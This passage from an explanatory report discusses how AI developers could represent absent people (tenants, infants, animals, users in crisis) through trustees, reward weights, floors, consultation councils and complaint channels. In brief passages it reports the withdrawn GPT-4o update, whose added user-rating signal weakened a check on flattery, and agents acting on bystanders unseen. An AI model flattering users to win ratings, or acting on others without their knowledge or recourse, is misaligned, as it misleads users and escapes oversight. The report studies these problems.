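The system can only simulate people who have rated something, so a group that nobody recruited cannot be on the jury, and a trustee has to rate a fair number of answers before the model can predict her ratings. The simulated jurors don't deliberate, so an advocate would have nobody to address. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a designer could pick a biased jury, and that platforms could use juries to evade blame for decisions that remain their own.

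Later work has improved the predictions and applied the idea to chatbots. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that predicts raters' judgments at least as well as jury learning, with the clearest gains on a safety dataset where raters often disagree, and trains about twice as fast. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) has a jury vote on answers drafted by a language model. Each juror is a reward model that mixes a few shared components in different proportions. Adding a juror requires finding only that juror's proportions, and in Freedman's demonstration 20 comparisons were enough to do this fairly well.

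That would suit a trustee with little time. But the method learns the shared components from the original raters, so a mixture can express only concerns on which those raters differed. If none of them cared whether a letter misstated a tenant's rights, the method might be unable to represent a trustee who cared mainly about that.

Freedman's demonstration also shows that the result depends on the voting rule as well as on who holds the seats. She simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, specifying their moral outlooks by hand, and drew 200 juries of 30 for each mix of centuries. When juries drawn evenly from all three centuries voted on a question about marriage, the sixteenth century's favorite answer won most often under two voting rules, though in fewer than half of the draws, and the twentieth century's favorite won most often under two others. The four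 rules agreed on only one of three questions. This was a small test with invented jurors, but a company that gave trustees half the seats could still tilt the result by its choice of voting rule.

### A separate score for the tenant

Trustees' ratings don't have to go into the pool at all. The company can fit a second reward model to them, so that each letter gets a user's score u and a tenant's score t, and then train the chatbot on a weighted sum:

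(1 − w)u + wt

The weight w doesn't depend on how many trustees there are, although a model fitted to very few ratings will be unreliable. Companies already choose weights of this kind. OpenAI writes that its reward signals "and their relative weighting" shape how its models behave.

The totals are 9 − 7w for letter A, 7 − w for letter B, and 4 + 4w for letter C. Letter A scores highest when w is below one third, B when w is between one third and 0.6, and C when w is above 0.6. A company that gave equal weight to landlord and tenant would get letter B.

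But the trustee may have misjudged the tenant, who perhaps likes to know exactly where she stands and would give A a 5. A's total is then 9 − 4w, which makes A best up to w = 0.625 and C best beyond that, so B never wins. With equal weights, A would score 7, B 6.5 and C 6. The trustee's mistake about one letter therefore replaces A with B, which the landlord and tenant rate lower on average. Someone could have caught this mistake by asking the tenant, but that isn't possible with an infant, and stand-ins in medicine make such mistakes often enough to matter.

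The weight can also shrink without anyone deciding to shrink it. OpenAI believed that the changes in its withdrawn GPT-4o update, including a new signal from users' ratings, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the landlord's company starts with equal weights, then adds a third, equally weighted signal that rewards letters users like. If this signal matches the landlord's scores, the tenant's weight falls from a half to a third, and letter A, which was behind, now ties with B.

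### A floor or a veto

The company could instead set a minimum for the tenant and do the best it can for the landlord above it:

maximize u subject to t ≥ τ

With the floor τ at 5, the trustee's score of 2 rules out letter A, and B wins because the landlord prefers it to C. If the tenant's real score for A is 5, A just qualifies and should have won, so the trustee's mistake changes the result again. But a floor is sensitive to different mistakes than a weight is. A is ruled out whether the trustee gives it a 2 or a 4, while a change from 4.9 to 5 lets it qualify and win. If the floor were 6, B would win on either the trustee's scores or the tenant's.

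A floor works like a weight that adjusts itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a system that generates several answers and picks the one with the highest r − λc, where r is helpfulness, c is harmfulness and λ is the weight on harm. It sets λ just high enough to keep average harm within a limit, because a higher λ would reduce helpfulness unnecessarily. In the landlord's case, the weight on the tenant would rise to one third, where B's score equals A's. If A had already met the floor, the tenant's weight would have been zero.

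A floor on the average score would not protect every tenant. A chatbot could meet an average floor of 5 by sending letter A to one tenant in four and letter B to the rest, since a quarter of 2 plus three quarters of 6 is 5. The landlords' average score would rise from 7 to 7.5, and a quarter of the tenants would get the letter the floor was meant to prevent. The floor has to apply to every letter instead.

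Somebody also has to decide whether a score of 5 is good enough, because a reward model learns only the gaps between answers, and adding ten points to every score would fit the data equally well. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) shows how this might work. The researchers scored generated answers with a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores ran from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge how many answers in each range were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 could serve as the threshold. Their system then favors helpfulness, subject to the threshold, as it writes each word, with no retraining. In one test it beat a method that used a weighted sum by 22.3% in GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness.

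A trustee could set a floor by marking a sample of letters as acceptable or unacceptable. If the trustee stands in for tenants, the company should have some real tenants mark the same letters. For infants or hens, it would have to compare several trustees and look at what happened to the infants or hens afterward.

A veto on a release sets a minimum standard for a whole model rather than for one answer. Without a veto, a warning may count for little, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in trials liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good. These testers were employees, not stand-ins for anybody, but a trustee who could only advise would have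 been in the same position. A full veto would give the trustee too much power, since she could hold up an update that improved medical advice because of how it wrote to tenants. A veto limited to letters about housing would be easier to defend.

### The worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a rule that needs neither a weight nor a minimum. It chooses the model π that maximizes:

min over groups g of F_g(π) − k · KL(π ‖ π₀)

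F_g(π) is the average score that group g's reward model gives to the chatbot's answers. The second term penalizes the chatbot, with strength k, for moving too far from the starting model π₀. In each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favor.

In the experiments, the algorithm had to infer the groups by sorting together raters who made similar choices. A company that had appointed trustees would know which ratings came from them and could skip this step. In one test with simulated users, ordinary training on a ten-to-one mixture produced a model that beat the original in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. The worst-off rule raised these figures to 57.5% and 60.0%. Every group in these tests had supplied ratings, so the tests didn't cover using the rule through a trustee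 for people who never rated anything.

When the rule is applied to the letters one at a time, it compares the lower of each letter's two scores. These are 2 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C, so B wins. B still wins if the tenant would give A a 5, so the trustee's mistake does no harm here. But the rule relies on the landlord and the trustee using the same scale. A trustee who halved every score would give the letters 1, 3 and 4, and C would win.

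| Rule | Trustee's scores for A, B, C (2, 6, 8) | Tenant's own scores (5, 6, 8) | Harsh trustee's scores (1, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | B | A | A and B tie |
| Floor of 5 | B | A | No letter qualifies |
| Worst-off party | B | B | C |

A trustee who knew about the rule could give harsh scores on purpose. Comparisons are harder to exaggerate than scores, but they contain less information. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, the results look the same whether everyone is indifferent or half feel strongly one way and half the other. A rule that aims to protect the losers therefore can't work with only one comparison per rater. Two per rater are enough in principle, under some assumptions about how people choose.

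A few trustees would therefore change very little in a common pool, but they can decide which letter the landlord gets if the company gives them their own reward model or a floor. Their mistakes can then decide the outcome too. How much weight they deserve depends on who they are and how the company chose them.

### Complaints after release

The tenant's first chance to react comes when the letter arrives. Frik and colleagues examined the feedback forms in 32 generative AI products and found that even users had trouble finding them and understanding the terms. The forms are also inside the product, which the landlord uses and the tenant doesn't see. A tenant who receives letter A has no thumbs-down button and may not know that a chatbot wrote it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime, and Frik and colleagues suggest that user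 feedback could help with this, but a company that relied on such feedback alone would hear from landlords and miss their tenants' complaints.

The problem is more serious with AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. An agent booking a trip might cancel another passenger's ticket, and Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the operator could have a complete record of this while the passenger has no notice and no way to get it corrected. They examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Tool use was clearly visible in 40 of them, but only one clearly showed a way for someone to challenge an action. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have complaint channels that they don't describe in public. An affected person would need to know at least which action involved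 her, who is responsible, and where to ask for a correction.

A stand-in could do some of this for her. A tenants' association, for example, could collect letters from many tenants and see that the letters all misstated the same notice period, which a single tenant would be unlikely to spot. The association would need a contact at the company and probably some right to an answer.

How the company uses the complaint matters as much as whether it receives it. If the complaint becomes one more comparison in the training data, it will be as diluted as the trustees' ratings were. It would be better to add it to the tests that every new version must pass before release. OpenAI did something similar for flattery after withdrawing its GPT-4o update. The same episode shows that a company can act quickly when it wants to. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night, three days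 after the rollout began, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. It was able to draw on two days of early usage and user feedback. Tenants' complaints would probably arrive more slowly, after the seven days in letter A had run out.

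## What have AI developers and lawmakers tried so far?

Some developers already ask outsiders how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI has clinicians judge what ChatGPT should say to people who are suicidal or delusional, and it has asked about a thousand members of the public to rank answers. Lawmakers have mostly encouraged such consultation without requiring it. These outsiders do some of what a trustee or advocate would do, but they usually speak for themselves or for the chatbot's users, and the company can overrule them.

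### Clinicians who judge for users in distress

OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries, comes fairly close to a group of trustees who rate answers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 of them worked on mental health over a few months. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated the replies of different models, and some gave general advice. Their work focused on users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, were thinking of suicide, or had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

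Unlike infants, these users can press the thumbs-up button. But a man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may well press it for a reply that agrees with him, and his rating is then little evidence of what is good for him. Such users are also too few to have much effect on pooled ratings. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At a billion users a week, that would be 700,000 and 1.5 million people.

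Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than the older GPT-4o, depending on the subject. OpenAI's automated tests compared the update with the previous GPT-5 and found that the share of replies meeting OpenAI's standard in difficult conversations about mental health rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI wrote that standard itself, although outside experts reviewed its definitions. OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without the clinicians' help, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from that help.

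The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. To see what this means for a company that relies on a single expert, suppose that every reply has a usual verdict and that each clinician independently gives it with probability p. Two clinicians then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.74, p must be about 0.85. A lone clinician would then give the less common verdict on about 15% of replies, so hiring experts doesn't remove the need for several of them. In practice, the disagreements probably cluster in the hardest cases. OpenAI's ordinary contractors agreed about as often in 2022, though they were choosing between answers.

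OpenAI has kept using clinicians since then. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how physicians review example replies, identify failures and define what makes a good reply. Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network also advised OpenAI on when ChatGPT should create a safety summary, which carries context from earlier in a conversation or from previous ones, and on how long the model should use it.

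In September 2026 OpenAI published a test that other developers can use, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, and it covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies. OpenAI mentions that people also ask ChatGPT how to support someone they care about. In those conversations the person in difficulty is absent, and a clinician who rates the reply has to consider both that person and the user.

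Outsiders can also test a chatbot without joining the developer's panel. Such evaluators have no say in training, but they can publish bad results. Transluce, an AI research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of chatbots from several companies. In August 2026 it reported that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. The companies helped with the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymized information about real conversations.

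### A council that said no

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of advisers on what healthy use of AI looks like at all ages. OpenAI chose the members, and it included several who study young people's development because teenagers use ChatGPT differently from adults. It named no teenagers to the council, though they can say a good deal about how a chatbot should talk to them.

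The council's role is to advise, and OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make." Before the council formally began, individual members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of those messages.

"Adult mode," a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, was a harder test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it within hours of the council's introduction in October 2025, and the company briefed the council on it in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says the members unanimously objected that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way in. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach." OpenAI had already told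 them it intended to go ahead.

The worry about minors had some basis, because OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have let in 12 million of them. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also describes the council's eight members as unanimous.

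OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026, but only partly because of the council, whose unanimous opposition in January had not been enough to stop the plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several other reasons. Engineers had trouble keeping illegal scenarios out of the model's writing, some employees thought the project didn't fit the company's mission, and some investors thought the likely profit was too small to justify the risk. The Next Web thought the investors' objection may have been decisive.

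The public learned of this advice through the press. If the council has objected to something less newsworthy, outsiders may have no way to tell whether OpenAI listened.

### Asking the public

Public exercises involve a wider group of people, most without special expertise. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had 1,000 Americans submit and rank statements about what would make AI safe for the public. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, the group was demographically representative, and OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them.

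Collective Constitutional AI, a project of Anthropic and CIP, went further by connecting the public's answers to a constitution. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which participants propose principles and then vote on some of the proposals. Infants can do neither, so a principle that protects them gets in only if an adult proposes it and enough other adults vote for it.

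In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third of the participants were in the United States, and all had to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts and explained the choices. A language model then ranked the same answers by how well they fit the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

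A researcher and a set of automated tools each turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, putting off others and rejecting the rest. It didn't check with the participants that the final wording matched what they meant. It published the data, so other researchers can look for opinions it passed over.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined why people preferred the answers they did, using criteria that participants had rated from −10 to 10, including some they had written themselves. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The women who might apply aren't in the conversation, but the participants protected their interests fairly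 well. The participants' leading criteria included challenging the stereotype and not encouraging advertisements aimed only at men. On average, they opposed simply helping the manager as far as the law allowed.

The scoring method in *CoVal* also gives a lone participant more influence than she would have in an ordinary pool of ratings. In the fuller version of the dataset, a criterion that an answer satisfies adds this much to the answer's score, before a final rescaling:

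average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

If 16 people all give a criterion a 10, it adds 20. If one person writes a criterion that nobody else sees and gives it a 10, it adds 10. That person therefore has half the influence of the 16 together, compared with a sixteenth under a simple sum. This rule could give an advocate for infants more influence, but it could do the same for someone with eccentric views. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views. They released both versions for studying disagreement and measuring how models behave, and did not present them as a new source of rewards for ChatGPT.

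The manager's question makes it obvious whom the answer could hurt. Participants did less well when the possible victims were less obvious. OpenAI acknowledges that they judged answers about erotica without considering children's safety. Five months after OpenAI published the survey, the wellbeing council raised that danger about adult mode. OpenAI's own staff were also worried about the plan, so the company didn't depend on the council to notice the problem. Still, in this case people whose job was to think about young users raised a concern that a public ranking had left out.

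Asking a different question might have helped the public as well. Bell and colleagues compared raters' reasons for preferring an answer with written survey responses about how AI should behave in general. The raters mostly wrote about whether an answer was direct and helpful, while fairness and safety came up much more often in the survey. One likely cause is that training has already removed most dangerous answers before raters see them. People who never think of infants while ranking two answers might think of them when asked what an AI system must never do.

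OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public input. AI agents might let more people take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, such agents interviewed people and then spoke for them, but most of the 746 participants preferred to speak for themselves. The method also relies on interviews, which infants cannot give.

OpenAI kept the final decision in all of its exercises, whether it was consulting experts or the public:

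| Exercise | Whose interests or views | Who chose the participants | What they could influence | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP's assembly, 2023 | The American public | CIP | A report that OpenAI promised to consider | The full report |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | The participants' own | OpenAI | Proposed changes to the Model Spec | The data and a summary of the changes |
| Wellbeing council, from 2025 | Users of all ages | OpenAI | Product plans, by advice only | Members' names; advice on adult mode, through the press |
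| Physician network, 2025 work | Users in mental distress | OpenAI | Model replies, ratings and safety tests | Overall results and rates of agreement |
| *CoVal*, 2026 | The participants' own | OpenAI | A scoring tool for models | The data and the method |

### A public council for constitutions

Employees of the AI companies still write most of the constitutions. McMullan and Frazier (2026) note in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the companies consult some outsiders, but no independent body settles disputes about what the documents mean. By their definition, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a constitution as a separate document.

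*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving the public a say through a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected American citizens. Members would train for three months, serve for two years, and choose three constitutions from those submitted. Companies, universities, nonprofits and any group that gathered 100,000 signatures could each submit one. The federal government would then require its AI contractors to adopt one of the three. The first council would not write its own constitution, but later councils could amend the ones in force.

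Frazier's plan includes no representative for absent parties. Drawing citizens at random leaves out infants, animals, and people in other countries who are affected by what an American chatbot writes. A children's charity could still draft a constitution and collect signatures for it. Someone could also speak for infants during the three months of training, although Frazier expects AI experts in government and industry to prepare the materials. Even then, a company could choose whichever of the three constitutions required the least of it on behalf of infants, or give up federal contracts.

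Frazier prefers a random sample partly because of what happened at Meta. When the company, then called Facebook, let users vote on some of its policies, too few took part. Its later Oversight Board consists mostly of prominent lawyers, former policymakers and civil society leaders, and Frazier complains that it has no direct connection to users. A panel of appointed stand-ins would be open to the same complaint.

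McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would often prevent the government from ordering AI companies to put a particular rule, such as one about infants, in their constitutions. In their view, a constitution is partly a statement of the company's values, and courts are suspicious of laws that make a company publish values it doesn't hold. The government could reply that a constitution is a set of instructions for a machine. McMullan and Frazier think this reply is stronger for practical provisions, such as care in giving medical advice, than for contested questions of ethics. By that reasoning, a rule about checking a baby's medicine dose would probably be easier to defend than one about how much a hen's suffering counts.

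They think the government has more freedom as a customer, because it can decline to buy models whose constitutions don't meet its requirements. It can probably also make companies disclose their constitutions. Disclosure would let a pediatrician see what a company had told its model about infants, though it wouldn't give infants a representative.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Article 27 requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights. Recital 96 suggests that they could involve representatives of the affected groups in the assessment. Recitals are part of the preamble to an EU law and help courts interpret the law, but they create no duties by themselves. A welfare office that used AI to evaluate benefit claims could ask a disability organization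 to help with its assessment, but would not have to.

Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) point out in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* that the Act doesn't require developers to involve outsiders either. Article 95 lists stakeholder participation and preventing harm to vulnerable people among the commitments companies may make voluntarily. The duty in Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and to private ones that provide public services, so it almost certainly doesn't cover a private landlord who uses a chatbot to write rent demands. It also applies to whoever uses the system rather than whoever trained it, so a representative would see the welfare office's system only after other people had finished rating its answers.

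In their toolkit, Hollanek and colleagues ask companies to do more than this. They ask them to distinguish the people who use a system from the people it affects, pay outsiders for their time, and appoint an officer to oversee complaints. They also warn against consulting people only for show. Companies don't have to follow either the toolkit or Article 95.

The Act gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces product rules, but doesn't guarantee them compensation. Hollanek and colleagues suggest that a future version of their toolkit could let people send complaints to a public interest organization, which would submit them to the authority together.

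### Animals

A fundamental rights assessment concerns people, so it gives a farmer no reason to consider his hens. Hollanek and colleagues' toolkit does include an optional exercise in which designers imagine the environment as one of their users, to get them thinking about nonhuman needs. The exercise doesn't require anyone to know about hens, and designers can interpret the environment's wishes however they like.

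The animal cases in Mishra and colleagues' benchmark are more demanding. In the case of the budgie with the dish of grit, clinical guidance fills the role of a trustee. The researchers chose the guidance and published how often each model abandoned it. A developer could use similar cases to produce comparisons for training.

The method works best where the owner and the vet both want a healthy bird and one of them is mistaken about a fact, such as whether it needs grit. A farmer who asks how many hens will fit in a shed may already know that fewer hens would be more comfortable. Advice written for farmers may already sacrifice some of the hens' comfort to lower costs, and a developer who used it as the reference answer would be training the model on that compromise. To avoid this, someone would have to say what is good for the hens before anyone considers egg prices.

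## How well do stand-ins judge what absent people want?

Researchers can't ask a hen whether a stand-in has understood her, but they have often tested stand-ins for people who can answer. They ask the stand-in to predict what a person wants, ask the person separately, and compare the two answers. Much of this work comes from medicine and psychology, and some comes from AI, where raters have tried to predict how another group would judge a piece of text.

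### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually turn to a relative or to someone the patient named in advance. Under the rule of substituted judgment, this stand-in should make the choice the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how often stand-ins correctly predict that choice. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins and 151 imaginary situations, most of them about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The follow-up article, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, gives the example of an imagined stroke that leaves the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. The patient says whether he would want a treatment in that state, and the stand-in separately predicts his answer.

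Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the stand-ins were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

Later reviews report similar accuracy but disagree about the value of discussion. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares studies in which the median agreement was 71% (range 33% to 100%). In one small study in that review, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% gain in accuracy. In another, stand-ins predicted better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew*, by contrast, cites evidence that discussion mainly makes stand-ins less likely to say they don't know.

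A figure such as 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the patients' wishes differed. In a separate study of 200 pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, stand-ins predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug and were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right more often.

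Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case, the stand-ins also said yes 97.5% of the time. Two people answering independently at that rate would agree about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.18, or (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951). On whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

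When the stand-ins in the stroke study were wrong, they more often refused something the patient would have accepted. They wrongly refused a procedure to remove the clot 17 times and wrongly accepted it 9 times. For a conventional clinical trial, the figures were 34 and 18. The errors were evenly split for the clot-dissolving drug, and the pattern may not hold for other treatments.

An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested its trustee for tenants on easy comparisons. Almost anyone can predict that tenants prefer a polite letter to an abusive one. The company would learn more from letters that tenants disagree about, or letters where their preferences would surprise a landlord.

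### Imagining and asking

Companies might hope to improve raters' guesses by telling them to rate as the affected person would. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested this kind of instruction in 25 experiments. Participants read emotions from faces, tried to detect lies, or predicted the tastes and opinions of strangers, friends and spouses. Some were told to take the other person's perspective, and others were not. In a preliminary survey of 336 people, about 68% expected the instruction to improve accuracy. Across all 25 experiments, the instruction reduced accuracy slightly, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.32). Most of the experiments showed no clear effect, so the safest conclusion is that the instruction doesn't help.

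The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some first wrote for five minutes about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. Others first spent five minutes asking their partner about some or all of the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
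|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would get about three right. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. Eyal and colleagues used largely unrelated statements, so asking about one topic may help more when opinions are related. The result may still explain why discussion often fails to help in medicine. For example, a father may tell his daughter that he values his independence without telling her whether he would accept a breathing machine for two weeks.

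The predictors were also all overconfident, and their confidence hardly varied with the method they used. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes a similar problem in medicine. In a study of African American dialysis patients, only 35% of patient and stand-in pairs agreed about the goals of end-of-life care, and agreement had little to do with how confident the stand-ins felt. A company therefore shouldn't give a trustee's ratings more weight because she sounds sure of them.

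It could still help to tell raters to rate as the tenant would. Everyone in Eyal and colleagues' experiments was already trying to predict another person's answer, whereas an ordinary rater may never think of the tenant without a reminder. There is some support for such an instruction in medicine, where one review found that relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. But the instruction doesn't tell raters what tenants want. A page of comments from tenants who had received such letters would probably be more useful, and an advocate could supply one.

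*Labeling in Their Shoes* (2025) reports a more favorable result for empathy. Raters who had done an exercise in taking other people's point of view agreed with experts about 10% to 20% more than ordinary raters did, and were much more consistent with one another. But the researchers compared the ratings with the experts' consensus, so the exercise might have made the raters more careful, or more like the experts, without making them better at predicting what the affected people would say.

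### Raters who judge for another group

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. Each rater said whether the comment offended them and how offensive people of the other political identities would find it. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between each group's own verdicts and outsiders' predictions.

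| Group | Who predicted | General comments | Comments on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | −0.04 |

On abortion, Republicans and independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats (kappa 0.57), but neither group's predictions matched what Democrats said. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because a majority among about six Democrats can easily change if one drops out. The predictions also came from small groups, though, and still agreed with each other, so the likelier explanation is that outsiders shared a mistaken picture of Democrats.

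Trustees can share the same mistaken beliefs, which is a serious problem for a company that hires several and takes their agreement as a sign that they are right. Three trustees who represent tenants but have never rented might agree on every letter because they have all picked up the same idea of what tenants are like.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to predict a group's views with a model instead. The model identified which group a comment was about, then predicted how members of that group would rate it, using their demographic traits and their answers to a survey about life online. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of the group's average rating were off by 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given only the text. Raters' opinions on whether toxic posts are a problem improved the predictions more than any other fact about them, including race.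 Fleisig and colleagues warned that such predictions are no substitute for recruiting members of the group.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates outsiders' mistakes more carefully than earlier work. It uses data from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025). At least 50 members of the group in question said whether they personally found each of 120 online comments toxic. Other raters, who never saw those answers, estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic.

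The human raters guessed too low on average. Predicting for another group made them less accurate, especially when women predicted men's answers. Averaging several raters helped at first, but the gains soon leveled off. (Language models made smaller errors than single human raters here, though most were worse than people at detecting where non-binary people's views differed from men's.)

Outsiders can overestimate harm as well as underestimate it. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A company therefore couldn't correct for the difference by adding a fixed amount to every outsider's score.

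People make such errors partly because they assume others think as they do. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) asked raters for their own opinion and for their guess at the average American's. The two matched 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ raters and 90% among raters over 67. Some of these guesses may have been right, but groups that disagree with one another can't all be close to the average.

Choosing a stand-in from the affected group seems to help somewhat. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), raters from the same group as a post's author were better than other raters at recognizing the emotions the author meant to express. The difference was statistically significant, but the two sets of raters overlapped a good deal in how well they did.

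### Twenty tenants or one expert?

Where members of a group can answer, a company could skip the stand-in and ask a few of them. Suppose it wants to know what share p of tenants prefer letter B to letter A. If it picks k tenants at random, the share who choose B will be right on average, with an expected squared error of:

p(1 − p) / k

With 20 tenants and an even split, this is 0.25 / 20 = 0.0125. The square root is about 0.11, so the typical error is 11 percentage points. Twenty tenants are therefore better than an expert whose estimates are typically off by more than that:

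| Expert's typical error | Tenants needed to match it, even split | Tenants needed, 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 64 |
| 10 points | 25 | 16 |
| 20 points | About 6 | 4 |

Hiring more experts helps less than one might expect. If each has an average bias b, their estimates vary around that bias with variance V, and the correlation between their errors is γ, Amin and colleagues show that the average of k experts has an expected squared error of:

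b² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Only the last term shrinks as the company hires more people. In an invented example, experts guess 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.3. One expert is typically off by 18 points, ten by 13.5, and an unlimited number by about 13. Twenty tenants would be off by 11 points, less than any number of these experts. Shared mistakes such as those about Democrats and abortion raise both b and γ.

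The company often needs to know only which letter most tenants prefer. If 65% of them prefer B, a random sample of 20 will favor B about 91% of the time, counting a tie as a coin toss. An expert would have to pick the majority's favorite at least that often to be as useful. If only 55% prefer B, the sample favors B only 67% of the time, though a wrong answer would disappoint fewer people.

These calculations assume that the 20 tenants are a random sample. If tenants as a whole are evenly split but 65% of volunteers prefer B, an estimate from 20 volunteers would typically be off by about 18 points, no better than the single expert's estimate in the invented example. A small sample also provides little information about differences within the group. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that five ratings per comment gave the best balance of cost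 and accuracy, but warned that no combined label would suit every demographic group.

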